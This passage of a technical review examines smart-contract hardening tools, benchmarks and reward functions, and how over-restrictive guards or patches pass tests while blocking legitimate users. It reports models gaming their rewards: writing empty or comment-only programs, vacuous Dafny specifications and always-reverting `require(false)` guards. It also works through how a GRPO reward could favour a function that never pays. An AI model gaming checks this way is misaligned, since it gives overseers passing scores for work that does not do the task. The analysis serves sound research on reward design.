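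Bobadilla and colleagues instead wrote 91 working exploits for a set of 143 vulnerable contracts and ran them against the patched versions. They got seven of the tools to run, and these stopped between 29% and 74% of the exploits. They also found that the tools preserved functionality inconsistently, which can raise these percentages because disabling a function stops every exploit that depends on it.

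### Trace2Inv and the cost to past users

The blockchain stores every transaction, so a contract already in use has a record of ordinary use. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts*, used this record to write guards and to measure how often those guards block ordinary transactions.

The tool Trace2Inv starts from 23 templates. One allows calls only from ordinary user accounts, not from other contracts. Another caps the number of tokens per withdrawal, and Trace2Inv sets that cap at the largest withdrawal in the history it learns from.

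The researchers tested it on 42 contracts that had been exploited in 27 attacks. They used 70% of each contract's earlier transactions to generate guards and the other 30% to test them. They counted a false positive when a guard blocked a test transaction that was not an attack.

One combination of guards blocked 23 of the 27 attacks, with an average false positive rate of 3.99%. Another blocked 20 attacks at a rate of 0.28%. The paper's abstract mentions the 23 attacks and the 0.28% in the same sentence, but they belong to different combinations. For comparison, the researchers ran InvCon+, which looks for any property that a contract's past transactions have always satisfied. It produced an average of 2,054 invariants per contract, and a new transaction failed if it broke any one of them. These invariants stopped three attacks and rejected 73.55% of ordinary transactions.

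A contract that rejected everything would have a false positive rate of 100%, so this measure can detect a frozen contract. But it can't count legitimate uses that nobody has tried yet. The rule against calls from other contracts had a false positive rate of only 0.2%, but it shuts out every user whose wallet is a contract. Some transaction histories were also very short. One contract had only five transactions before its attack, which leaves one or two for the test.

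The false-positive rate doesn't show how badly a rejection affects the user. Chen and colleagues examined ten false positives from the withdrawal cap and ten from the rule against contract callers. All ten users blocked by the cap could have split their withdrawal into smaller ones, but none of those blocked by the caller rule had a simple way around it.

### How FLAMES learned to write guards

*FLAMES* (Eshghie, Morello and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of the same name for hardening contracts automatically. The method needs only the source code, so it can be used on new contracts, which have no transaction history.

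The researchers collected 514,506 distinct Solidity files, which contained about 5.3 million `require` statements. For each training example, they hid the condition inside one `require` in a file. They then trained the model to restore it from the surrounding code, a method called fill-in-the-middle training. They started from Code Llama, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained one version on 20,000 examples and another on 100,000.

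Many contracts were too long for the model, so the researchers shortened them. They kept the function in question, the functions that call it, the relevant modifiers and the state variables, but reduced other functions to their names and arguments.

To harden a contract, the user places an empty `require` at the start or end of a function, and the model fills in the condition. The user doesn't have to know what is wrong with the contract. The model has learned what developers usually write there, but its training didn't cover whether a condition stops an attack or locks anyone out.

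On 5,000 conditions held back from training, the larger version's output compiled 96.7% of the time. It was identical or logically equivalent to the developer's condition in 2,226 cases (44.5%), provably stricter in 209, and provably looser in 237.

Some of the stricter conditions would affect ordinary users. One developer required a payment of at least the price times the number of items. FLAMES required exactly that amount, so the transaction would revert if a buyer overpaid. In another contract, the developer required the caller to hold at least `_amount` tokens, but FLAMES multiplied `_amount` by 10¹⁸. If `_amount` was already in the token's smallest unit, the caller would need 10¹⁸ times as many tokens as the developer required.

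### Passing the functional tests

Eshghie and colleagues tested FLAMES against attacks on 108 vulnerable contracts from the benchmark that grew out of the 2025 repair study. Each contract came with a working exploit and tests of its normal functions. A guard succeeded only if the guarded contract compiled, passed all the functional tests and stopped the exploit.

The larger version of FLAMES succeeded on 22 of the 108 contracts when it placed the guard at the end of the function. The original Code Llama succeeded on at most 16, when it placed the guard at the start.

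The researchers tried three placements (the start, the end and both), for 324 attempts per model. FLAMES preserved functionality in 220 (67.9%), compared with 134 (41.3%) for Code Llama. Only 63 or 64 of the 220 also stopped the exploit, depending on whether the model's input included its earlier guards, so most of the guards that passed the functional tests did not prevent the attack.

FLAMES also wrote `require(false)` in 20 cases, always at the end of a function, so the function runs and then reverts all its changes. Training on 100,000 examples instead of 20,000 did not reduce this number. The guard fails the functional tests if they include a call to the function that should succeed. If they don't, and the exploit uses that function, the guard counts as a success.

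Less obvious restrictions can get through too. This is a simplified version of a function that Eshghie and colleagues use as an example, with the two guards FLAMES added:

```solidity
function cashOut(uint amount) public {
    require(amount > 0);                          // added
    if (amount <= balances[msg.sender]) {
        if (msg.sender.call.value(amount)()) {
            balances[msg.sender] -= amount;
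        }
    }
    require(balances[msg.sender] >= minDeposit);  // added
}
```

The function sends the ether before it lowers the user's balance, so it is vulnerable to reentrancy. The researchers present the guards as an example of preserving functionality without stopping the attack, and write that ordinary withdrawals are unaffected.

However, a full withdrawal leaves the user with a balance of zero, so if `minDeposit` is above zero, the last line reverts the whole call. The user can never withdraw everything, just as in the strict vault from the second section. The functional tests evidently didn't cover this case.

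FLAMES did better on a real attack from June 2024. The token APEMAGA had a public function, `family`, that destroyed about 99.9% of the tokens in whatever account the caller named. The attacker called it three times on an exchange pool's account, which made the token look scarce, and then sold tokens to the pool at an inflated price. FLAMES added a condition that the named account must be the caller's own. The condition is equivalent to the published fix and stopped the attack in a replay.

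### Replaying a contract's real transactions

The exploit replay didn't show how the APEMAGA guard would have affected earlier users, but a follow-up study by some of the same researchers did. In *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026) wrote guards by hand for 28 contracts that attackers had robbed. Two researchers worked independently on each contract, for up to eight hours, and tried to stop the attack without disturbing legitimate use. All 28 guards blocked the attacks. The researchers could not write a guard for another 25 attacks.

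FLAMES then replayed all 108,637 earlier transactions that had reached one of the guarded functions, each on the blockchain's state at the time. It ran each one with and without the guard, and compared whether the transaction succeeded, which inner calls failed and what it stored. In 43 cases the guard caused a revert in an inner call, which a check of the transaction's overall success could have missed.

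The outcome stayed the same for 98.3% of the transactions. But two contracts account for 93% of the transactions, and their guards changed almost no outcomes. Among the other 7,838 transactions, the guards changed the outcome of 1,522, or 19%.

| Contract | What the guard requires | Earlier calls | Calls changed | The researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearn yDAI | Only the governance address may call `earn` | 93 | 88 | Guard too strict |
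| QTN | The caller in `transfer` is an exchange's router contract | 1,406 | 782 | Guard too strict |
| Inverse Finance | A price stays within 10% of a reference value | 49 | 41 | Limit too tight |
| Nimbus | A trade respects the pool's pricing rule | 862 | 466 | Use the design never intended |
| APEMAGA | Callers may destroy only their own tokens | 11 | 10 | Earlier attacks |

All 88 of the Yearn calls came from one account, a bot that ran a routine task on a schedule. The guard would have stopped the bot along with the attacker. Across all the contracts, 969 of the 1,526 changed transactions involve guards that the researchers themselves classed as too strict or too tight.

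The ten calls that the APEMAGA guard rejected were earlier attacks of the same kind, so its higher rejection count does not show that it is worse than Yearn's guard. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that two of Trace2Inv's false positives were previously unreported attacks. A rejection count is meaningful only after someone has examined the rejected transactions.

Bobadilla and colleagues describe the Nimbus callers as ordinary traders whose trades broke a rule that the faulty contract didn't enforce. They count rejecting these trades as correct, but a trader might call it over-restriction. Settling the disagreement requires a specification of which trades the contract should accept.

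Six of the 28 functions had no earlier transactions to replay. For these, a guard of `require(false)` would have blocked the attack, and the replay could not have shown that it also blocks legitimate transactions. A contract that a model has just written also has no earlier transactions to replay.

Bobadilla and colleagues also checked whether FLAMES could produce their handwritten guards. It matched two of the 28, the ones for APEMAGA and Inverse Finance. The Inverse Finance guard changed the outcome of 41 of 49 earlier calls, so matching a human expert's guard doesn't show that a guard is harmless.

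### The patch mode of EVMbench

EVMbench covers larger changes than a single `require`. The benchmark, which OpenAI developed with the investment firm Paradigm, contains 117 vulnerabilities from 40 audits (OpenAI, *Introducing EVMbench*, 2026). Most come from public contests in which auditors compete to find faults. In its patch mode, an AI agent edits a project's code to remove the vulnerabilities.

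According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026), the grading rule requires that the project's original tests still pass and that the exploit tests fail. OpenAI also checked that each vulnerability in this mode was exploitable and that an agent could fix it without breaking compilation. If an agent deletes a function that the tests call, the tests no longer compile, but it can avoid this by putting `require(false)` inside the function instead.

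Press reports gave GPT-5.3-Codex a patch score of 41.5%. OpenAI gave no patch score in its announcement, but it did report that agents have trouble keeping a contract fully functional while removing subtle vulnerabilities. It didn't break down the failures, so there is no count of patches that stopped the attack but broke an original test.

Scores rise sharply when the agent gets help. According to Peng and colleagues, GPT-5.2 scored 90.2% in patch mode after a hint about which mechanism was broken. EVMbench concludes that the main difficulty is finding the vulnerability. Peng and colleagues agreed and, with limited computing power, left patch mode out of their re-evaluation of 26 agent configurations.

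The 90.2% score is evidence only that an agent with a hint can usually satisfy the grader. A hint about the broken mechanism helps an agent whether it repairs the mechanism or simply blocks it. The score alone can't show how many patches were repairs and how many were restrictions that the original tests didn't detect.

### What the original tests can miss

The faulty vault from the second section shows how a restriction could pass. Suppose the project has one original test, which deposits 3 tokens, withdraws 2 and checks the user's wallet. The exploit test deposits 1 token, withdraws 1 and checks that the vault now owes more than it holds.

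An agent adds the strict vault's guard, `require(amount < credit)`, and leaves the faulty line unchanged. The original test still passes because it leaves one token in the vault, and the exploit test fails because it requires a full withdrawal. The patch satisfies both parts of the rule, although it locks the user's last token in the vault. If the original test had only made a deposit, the agent could have blocked all withdrawals.

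The original tests are likely to be weak where the agent changes the code. They all pass on the faulty contract, since otherwise the developers would probably have found the fault. That rules out a test that withdraws all 3 tokens and then checks that the credit is zero, because it would have exposed the bug. The tests could still include one that makes the same withdrawal but checks only the wallet, and it would fail on the over-strict patch.

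The benchmark's builders can write better tests than the original developers because they know the fault. They could add tests of legitimate calls close to the fault, confirm that a correct human fix passes, and hide these tests from the agent. For the vault, the tests would include the full withdrawal with both checks.

A fault in the Coinbase Smart Wallet, one of the benchmark's detection tasks, shows how tempting an over-strict patch can be. The wallet can exist on several blockchains, and certain signed instructions are valid on all of them. One such instruction removes an owner by their position in a list. The lists can differ between chains, so it might remove the right owner on one chain and the wrong owner on another.

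The simplest patch would make this instruction valid on only one chain. That would stop the attack, but owners could no longer remove someone on every chain with a single signature. The actual fix specifies the owner to remove by identity instead of position. A grader could tell these patches apart only if a test carried out a legitimate removal on a second chain.

Exploit tests can also miss bad patches. In the vault example, `require(amount != 1)` would pass the original test and stop the exploit test, but an attacker could deposit and withdraw 2 tokens instead. An exploit test can also fail for the wrong reason. If a patch pauses the whole vault, the exploit fails at its first deposit, before it reaches the faulty line. Bobadilla and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of handwritten guards by checking that each attack failed at the vulnerable step, with the guard's own error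 message.

### Disputed vulnerabilities and remembered fixes

The grading rule relies on there being a real vulnerability to fix. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security company that maintains a widely used Solidity library, reviewed the part of EVMbench's dataset from after August 2025. It concluded that at least four findings labelled high severity were not exploitable.

According to one of them, an attacker can drain deposits through an arithmetic underflow, where a subtraction goes below zero and wraps around to a huge number. The attack can't work because the contract uses a version of Solidity that reverts on underflow. According to another, an attacker can use reentrancy to drain a pool by burning the same pool shares several times. OpenZeppelin points out that the proof of concept reads an outdated balance halfway through the process. If the attacker tried to burn more shares than they owned,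 the whole transaction would revert.

OpenZeppelin's criticism is about the dataset in general, but similar mistakes in the patch tasks would distort grading. If the exploit test fails on the original contract, an agent can pass by changing nothing. OpenAI's check that the vulnerabilities were exploitable should prevent this. A test that relies on an outdated balance is harder to catch, because the exploit can appear to succeed even though nobody loses money. The agent would then have to forbid harmless behaviour to pass, and the benchmark would reward an unnecessary restriction.

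OpenZeppelin and Peng et al. also warn that models may have seen the answers during training. About 36 of the 40 audited projects predate August 2025, and the audit reports are public. In patch mode, a model might remember the fix as well as the fault. This would raise its score and could make its patches less restrictive than usual, since an auditor's fix normally keeps the function working. With an unfamiliar contract, the model would have no fix to copy, so its patches might be more restrictive than those in the benchmark.

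## SmartCoder-R1: a security reward with no term for working functions

If developers train a model with a grader that wrongly accepts over-restricted patches, the grader's mistakes also influence the code the model later writes. *Towards Secure and Explainable Smart Contract Generation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents SmartCoder-R1, a language model trained to write Solidity functions. Its training rewards well-formed reasoning and code that compiles and passes a security scan, but no part of the reward depends on whether the function works.

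### Learning from automatic checks

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the tokens in example answers that developers provide. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answers, a program called the reward function scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For code, the reward function might run a compiler, tests or a vulnerability scanner.

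A score means little by itself, because 0.5 may be good for a hard task and poor for an easy one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, therefore samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their scores. In its usual form, the advantage of answer *i* is

*Aᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

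where *Rᵢ* is the answer's reward. Training raises the probability of the tokens in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for an answer with a negative one. If all the answers in a group have the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

GRPO also limits how fast the model changes. It caps the benefit of changing a token's probability in a single update, and it subtracts a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a fixed copy of its starting version.

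### The three parts of the reward

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model for code, in three stages. They first trained it to predict the next token in 186,397 Ethereum contracts and 100,000 pieces of general code, mathematics and text. The second stage was supervised fine-tuning on 7,998 examples, each with an existing contract, a requirement for one function, step-by-step reasoning about security and the finished function. DeepSeek-V3 drafted these examples, and human experts checked that the code compiled, met the requirement and avoided a list of known vulnerabilities.

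The third stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO, on a set of 1,691 samples of which 1,200 were for training. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers, and each answer received this reward:

*R* = 0.3 × compilation + 0.5 × security + 0.2 × format

Each part is either 0 or 1. The compilation part is 1 if the Solidity compiler accepts the code. The format part is 1 if the answer contains at least three reasoning steps followed by a separate code block.

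The security part of the reward uses regular expressions and analysis scripts to search the code and the reasoning for known vulnerability patterns. These include functions that send ether before updating the contract's records, missing access checks such as `onlyOwner`, unsafe uses of `delegatecall` (which runs another contract's code on this contract's data), and unchecked arithmetic in old versions of Solidity. Yu and colleagues deliberately made the scan conservative, so it sometimes flags safe code.

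Oddly, under this formula, well-formatted code that fails to compile but passes the scan scores 0.7, while code that compiles but gets flagged scores 0.5. This wouldn't happen if the scan automatically failed code that doesn't compile, but Yu and colleagues don't specify whether it does.

### Functional correctness rose anyway

Yu and colleagues tested the model on 756 functions from 289 deployed contracts. For each function, they wrote unit tests based on the original implementation and ran the generated version against them. They did not use these tests in the reward.

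| Share of functions | Before reinforcement learning | After | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile | 84.26% | 87.70% | 84.13% |
| Vulnerable, among those that compile | 18.68% | 8.60% | 30.82% |
| Compile and are secure | 68.52% | 80.16% | 58.20% |
| Compile and pass the functional tests | 32.67% | 53.84% | 52.91% |
| Compile, are secure and pass the tests | 24.21% | 50.53% | 30.29% |

The share of working functions rose by 21 percentage points. This is good evidence that the model did not learn to freeze functions on a large scale, because a function that always reverts fails any test that expects a call to succeed. The compilation rate rose by only about three points, so better compilation can't explain the improvement. The paper doesn't isolate the cause of the improvement.

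Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in Python in *Beyond Execution*. They trained diffusion language models, which refine a whole program over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. One of them, DiffuCoder, solved 53.9% of HumanEval problems after training with a reward based on tests, and 67.1% with a reward based only on the code checker Pylint. Most early attempts failed the tests and scored zero, so the test-based reward gave the model little to learn from, whereas Pylint still distinguished better attempts from worse ones. Pylint's advantage was much smaller on the harder LiveCodeBench problems (15.5% against 14.9%).

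A reward without tests can therefore improve functional correctness if the model already makes serious attempts at the task. But it doesn't distinguish attempts that work from those that don't. Of SmartCoder-R1's functions that the evaluation counted as secure, 37% still failed the functional tests, down from 65% before reinforcement learning. The paper doesn't report how many of the failing functions rejected legitimate calls and how many did the wrong thing.

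The security figures are less certain. A vulnerability rate of 8.60% would be about 57 of the 663 functions that compiled, but the paper's breakdown of the remaining faults counts 83 vulnerable functions.

When Yu and colleagues raised the security weight to 0.7 and lowered the compilation weight to 0.1, functional correctness fell to 45.90% and the vulnerability rate rose to 15.28%. Because vulnerabilities also increased, the drop in correctness may not mean that a stronger security reward produces over-restricted code. Equal weights of 0.4 for security and compilation also lowered functional correctness, to 49.21%. With one result per setting, it is hard to separate a trend from chance.

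### A function that never pays, in a group of four

Yu and colleagues begin with an example of bad code from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The task was to write a withdrawal function that pays a developer's fee first and sends the rest of the money to a recipient. This is a simplified version, with an access check added:

```solidity
function withdraw(address to) public onlyOwner {
    uint balance = address(this).balance;
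    uint fee = balance <= devSup ? balance : devSup;
    payable(devAddress).transfer(fee);
    payable(to).transfer(balance);   // should be balance - fee
}
```

The variable `devSup` holds the fee still owed to the developer. After the first transfer, the contract no longer holds the full `balance`, so the second transfer fails and the whole call reverts, including the developer's payment. Nobody can withdraw anything while the contract holds ether and owes a fee. The fault therefore locks ether in, like the one in the Akutars auction, rather than causing the "double payment" that Yu and colleagues say could drain the contract.

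Suppose a model writes this function as one of four answers. The other three pay both parties correctly but update `devSup` only after sending the ether. This order is safe because `transfer` gives the recipient too little gas to call back into the contract, but a conservative scan could still flag it. The faulty function has none of the patterns listed above, so assume it passes the scan. All four compile and have acceptable reasoning.

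| Answer | Compilation | Security | Format | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three that pay correctly | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 each | −0.58 each |
| One that always reverts | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | +1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.217. Training would make the function that never pays more likely and the three working functions less likely. This is an inference from the formula, and Yu and colleagues did not report observing it.

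Reducing the security weight would not help here. If the four answers differ only in the security part, the weight multiplies both the gap between their rewards and the standard deviation, so any positive weight gives the same advantages. A larger group makes the effect stronger. With one frozen function and seven flagged ones, as could happen in SmartCoder-R1's groups of eight, the frozen function's advantage is +2.65.

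### What may hold this back

GRPO can only reinforce answers the model writes. Supervised fine-tuning had already taught SmartCoder-R1 to imitate expert-checked functions, so it may rarely have written one that always reverts. Such functions can still appear by mistake, as the withdrawal example shows.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model also discourages large changes in behavior. But its coefficient is only 0.001, and Yu and colleagues report no experiments with other values.

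The scan probably matters most. It searches for dangerous patterns and ignores most guards, so an unnecessary `require` usually doesn't raise the security score. The frozen function scores higher than the working ones only when the scan flags them. If they all pass, they all score 1.0 and the advantages are zero. Access checks are an exception, because the scan looks for missing ones. Adding `onlyOwner` to a function meant for ordinary users could raise its security score from 0 to 1 while locking those users out, as in the gated vault.

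Researchers have seen a model exploit this kind of reward outside Solidity. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) first rewarded a model only for code in which a detector found no defects. The model learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments. They then also rewarded it for the share of unit tests its code passed.

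Writing unit tests for thousands of tasks takes a lot of work, so *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each new program with the one the model wrote for the same task before training. The reward penalises large deletions and gives secure code a bonus for keeping a similar structure. Under this formula, an empty program that counts as secure scores −3, while a secure program with the original length and structure scores 8. Removing the structure term lowered the average functionality score by 5.55 percentage points.

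This substitute detects deletion well but over-restriction poorly. Adding a line that makes a program stop immediately hardly changes its length or structure. If the new program still counts as secure, it scores almost 8.

### Adding a fuzzed invariant to the reward

Suppose the reward had a fourth part, worth 0.5 if a fuzzer finds no broken invariant. In the group above, a suitable invariant would be that the developer never receives more than the agreed fee. The three working functions satisfy it, and so does the frozen one, because it never pays anyone. Every reward would rise by 0.5, so the advantages would stay at −0.58 and +1.73.

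If one of the three working functions had a real fault and broke the invariant, its reward would stay at 0.5, while the other two would score 1.0 and the frozen function 1.5. Their advantages would be −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, respectively. Training would still favour the frozen function, even though the fuzzer had identified the faulty one.

If the fuzzer replaced the scan, the three working functions in the original group would no longer lose points for a harmless pattern, so all four functions would receive the same reward. The fuzzer could also catch logical faults that match no known pattern, such as the one in the faulty vault. But on a hard task, where every usable attempt breaks an invariant, the frozen function would again be the only one to receive the full reward. To distinguish it from a working function, the reward would also have to check that some calls succeed.

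Fuzzing would also slow training. SmartCoder-R1's training makes five passes through 1,200 prompts with eight answers each, so it would need up to 48,000 fuzzing campaigns. At one minute each, that is 800 hours of machine time, although many campaigns could run in parallel.

### How other contract generators learn

None of the contract generators from 2026 described here learns from fuzzing, partly because running a generated contract is harder than running a single function. In *Repository-Level Solidity Code Generation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a whole contract may depend on other files, particular library versions and a specific compiler. If any of these is missing, the contract won't compile, even if its logic is correct. They studied prompting and supervised fine-tuning, and built a benchmark of 5,470 contracts with written requirements.

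*RAPO-Sol* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same benchmark and gives the same reason for training without compiler or test feedback. Its method learns from pairs of contracts, in which the preferred contract is the original and the rejected one is a copy with small, harmful changes. Most of the listed changes loosen the contract, for example by deleting an owner check or making an internal function public. These pairs therefore mostly train a model to keep guards, and do little to discourage it from adding unnecessary ones.

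A few of the changes make the contract more restrictive. One replaces `amount <= balance` with `amount < balance`, the same mistake as in the strict vault. Another removes `payable`, the keyword that lets a function accept ether. Pairs like these teach a model to avoid over-restriction, and the method could include more of them without running any code. The benefit would hardly show up in the evaluation, though, because it measures how closely the generated text resembles the original contract, and a one-character change makes almost no difference to that score.

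*SolAgent* (2026) describes a system that does use tools while it writes, compiling contracts with Forge, checking them with Slither and revising them. The records of this process can then be used to train a smaller model. For Python, *SecureCodeRL* (2026) combines test results with a penalty for security warnings, so code that passes the tests but triggers serious warnings gets a lower reward.

An earlier contract generator included functional tests in its training. Mridul and Seneviratne (2025), in *Curriculum-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Synthesizing Gas-Efficient Financial Derivatives Contracts*, trained a small neural network to assemble contracts from a library of prewritten code snippets. The network first learned to produce contracts that compile, then to reduce the gas they use. Unit tests ran each contract's functions and compared the resulting balances with values calculated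 separately in Python.

These tests matter because rewarding low gas use can, on its own, favour functions that revert early. In one example, optimisation reduced a settlement function's gas use from 38,931 to 13,958. By the paper's formula, functions that average 13,958 gas score about 824 points. Functions that revert after 3,000 gas would score about 943 if the tests didn't count. Mridul and Seneviratne say failed tests significantly affect the reward, but don't give the size of the penalty. It would have to exceed about 120 points to remove the incentive in this example.

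## SpecRL and Re:Form: rewards that reject empty specifications

Researchers who train language models to write formal specifications face a similar problem. A specification can pass an automatic check because it requires nothing of the program or permits no calls. The rewards in SpecRL and Re:Form measure how much a specification leaves out, and the same idea can be applied to contracts.

The studies in this section use Dafny, a programming language from Microsoft Research with a built-in verifier. The programmer gives each method (a kind of function) a precondition, marked `requires`, which its inputs must satisfy, and a postcondition, marked `ensures`, which its result must satisfy. The programmer may also add hints such as loop invariants, which hold on every pass through a loop. The verifier translates the code and these annotations into logical formulas and passes them to a solver,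 as the Certora Prover does. If the proof succeeds, the postcondition holds for every input that satisfies the precondition.

Dafny can also describe smart contracts. In *Deductive Verification of Smart Contracts with Dafny*, Cassez, Fuller and Antón Quiles (2022) wrote contracts and their specifications in Dafny. They had no compiler from Dafny to EVM code, but considered the translation into Solidity straightforward.

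### A precondition that permits no calls

This method should return the credit a user has left after a withdrawal:

```dafny
method Withdraw(credit: nat, amount: nat) returns (rest: int)
  requires false
  ensures rest == credit - amount
{
  rest := 1000000;
}
```

The verifier must prove that every input satisfying the precondition gives a result satisfying the postcondition. No input satisfies `false`, so there is nothing to prove. Dafny accepts the method even though it returns a million regardless of the user's credit, and it would also accept `ensures 1 == 2`.

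The closest Solidity counterpart is a function that always reverts:

```solidity
function withdraw(uint amount) public {
    require(false);
    credit += 1000000;
}
```

The last line would ruin the vault from the second section if it took effect, but no call reaches it. In both languages, the check succeeds whatever the rest of the function contains.

The Dafny and Solidity functions behave differently when called. Dafny's verifier rejects any code that calls `Withdraw` without proving the precondition, and reachable code cannot prove `false`. The compiled program normally doesn't check the precondition, so if unverified code calls the method, the body runs and returns a million. Solidity checks its guard at run time, so the guard stops every caller.

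On a blockchain, no verifier checks the caller's code beforehand, and the proof of a verified method doesn't cover calls that break its precondition. A programmer who translates the method into a public Solidity function therefore has to turn the precondition into a guard. If the precondition is stronger than necessary, the guard makes the function over-restricted.

Dafny can expose a method's empty precondition if another method in the program needs to call it. Dafny checks the call against the called method's specification, so the caller fails to verify. A program with only one method has no caller to expose the problem.

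### Re:Form compares each specification with a reference

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to add missing specifications to Dafny programs. Their dataset had about 20,000 programs, most translated from Python. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a reference specification for each one.

The initial reward was for annotated programs that compile and verify. Models trained on it learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove and to write clauses that are true of any program, such as `ensures -1.111 == -1.111`.

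Yan and colleagues then added what they call a subset reward. Let *P*ᵣ and *Q*ᵣ be the precondition and postcondition of the reference, and let *P* and *Q* be the model's. The model earns the reward if the verifier can prove both of these statements:

- *P*ᵣ ⇒ *P*
- *P*ᵣ ⇒ (*Q* ⇒ *Q*ᵣ)

The top line requires the model's specification to permit every call that the reference permits, and the bottom line requires it to guarantee at least as much about the results of those calls.

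The condition on preconditions penalises over-restriction directly. If the reference for a withdrawal permits any amount up to the user's credit, a model that writes `requires false` gets no reward, because its specification permits no calls. A model that writes `requires amount < credit`, like the strict vault's guard, also gets no reward, because its specification excludes a withdrawal of the full credit. Unlike a canary, the implication covers every input, so it fails if the model's specification wrongly excludes even one withdrawal.

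A model could satisfy this condition by dropping all preconditions. But then the verifier would have to prove the postcondition for every input, including those the program can't handle, and the model would often lose its reward for verification.

In one example, a method searches a grid for a princess, marked `p`, and returns her position. The reference specification requires the grid to contain a princess. A model trained with the subset reward dropped this requirement and specified that if the method returns (−1, −1), the grid contains no princess. Yan and colleagues call this specification strictly stronger than the reference. But as printed, it also allows results with −1 in only one coordinate, which the reference rules out.

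They tested the models on 512 programs held back from training. The last column of this table divides the third column by the second:

| Model and training | Verified | Verified and at least as strong as the reference | Share of verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, before reinforcement learning | 33.6% | 18.0% | 54% |
| 0.5B, reward for verification | 92.8% | 20.7% | 22% |
| 0.5B, subset reward added | 65.8% | 30.1% | 46% |
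| 14B, before reinforcement learning | 62.9% | 34.2% | 54% |
| 14B, reward for verification | 92.6% | 37.3% | 40% |
| 14B, subset reward added | 85.9% | 55.3% | 64% |

When the reward covered only compilation and verification, the smallest model's verification rate almost tripled, but the share of specifications that matched or beat the reference rose by less than three percentage points. Anyone who looked only at the verification rate would have chosen the wrong reward for both models. (A specification that falls short of the reference isn't necessarily empty, since it may lack just one clause.)

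The subset reward depends on the quality of the reference. In the princess example, the reference excluded a case that the program handles, and a model that copied the exclusion would have lost no reward. The reward is also all or nothing, so `requires false` and `requires amount < credit` score the same, although the first forbids every withdrawal and the second forbids only withdrawing the full credit.

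### SpecRL counts the wrong results a specification rejects

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reference with tests. They ran each program on a few inputs and changed the actual outputs to wrong ones. A good specification should reject these altered input-output pairs, called spectests, and its completeness score is the share it rejects.

Their example method returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. For the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the real result is 5 and the altered results are 14, 100 and 3. For the empty array, the altered result is 99.

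One specification covers only non-empty arrays and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. It rejects 3 but accepts 14 and 100. It also accepts 99 for the empty array, because a specification doesn't constrain outputs for inputs outside its precondition. It rejects one of the four results, so it scores 1/4. Another specification covers all arrays and also requires the result to be an element of any non-empty array. It rejects everything except the 99 and scores 3/4. Requiring the result for an empty array to be −1 rejects the 99 too and raises the score to 4/4.

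An unnecessary precondition lowers the score because the specification then accepts any result for the inputs that the precondition excludes. Adding `requires a.Length > 0` to the complete specification lowers the score from 4/4 to 3/4, and adding `requires false` lowers it to zero. But the score depends on which inputs the tests include. Adding `requires a.Length == 5` also gives 3/4, although it excludes arrays of every other length.

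The full reward has four stages, and a specification has to pass each stage to reach the next:

*R* = 0.05 (readable code) + 0.15 (compiles) + 0.30 (verifies) + 0.50 × (share of spectests rejected)

Huang and colleagues give zero reward if the model changes the program or adds an `assume` statement, which makes the verifier accept a condition without proof. They also give zero for vacuous annotations such as `ensures true` and `requires false`. Without this rule, an empty specification that verifies would score 0.50 and a serious attempt that compiles but fails to verify would score 0.20, so GRPO, the training method from the previous section, would favour the empty specification.

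The ban works only if it detects an empty specification. If it only matched a list of phrases, `ensures -1.111 == -1.111` would still score 0.50. A serious attempt scores more than that if it verifies and rejects at least one test. But if no serious attempt in the group verifies, the disguised empty specification gets the highest reward. This could happen often on hard programs, because even the best SpecRL model failed to verify about nine times in ten on the main benchmark.

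That benchmark has 232 long programs, which Huang and colleagues did not use in training. After reinforcement learning, 10.4% of the specifications from their 7-billion-parameter model verified, nearly twice the earlier rate, and its completeness score rose from 18.2% to 24.3%. When they trained the same model with a reward based on Re:Form's, completeness was 17.6%. The completeness scores are higher than the share of specifications that verified, so they must include some that failed verification.

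Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.80% |
| Reward without spectests | 19.11% |
| Full reward | 22.24% |
| Reward without verification | 29.42% |

Removing verification gave the highest completeness score, but the share of specifications that verified fell below 1.72%, its level before reinforcement learning. A specification can reject more wrong results by also rejecting correct ones. In the extreme case, `ensures false` rejects every test, but no method that returns a result can satisfy it. The verifier prevents this by checking that the specification accepts what the program does.

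In another example from the paper, a method searches a list for a name and returns true or false. The reference postcondition requires that if the result is true, the name is in the list. A method that always returns false would satisfy this, so the postcondition has the same weakness as a list of invariants that a frozen contract satisfies. The reference postcondition rejected only two of the eight spectests.

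The model trained with the Re:Form-style reward added a condition that if the first item matches, the result must be true. This specification was provably stronger than the reference, so it earned the full reward, and improving it further would not have earned more. It rejected five of the eight tests. The SpecRL model specified that the result is true exactly when the name is in the list, and this specification rejected all eight.

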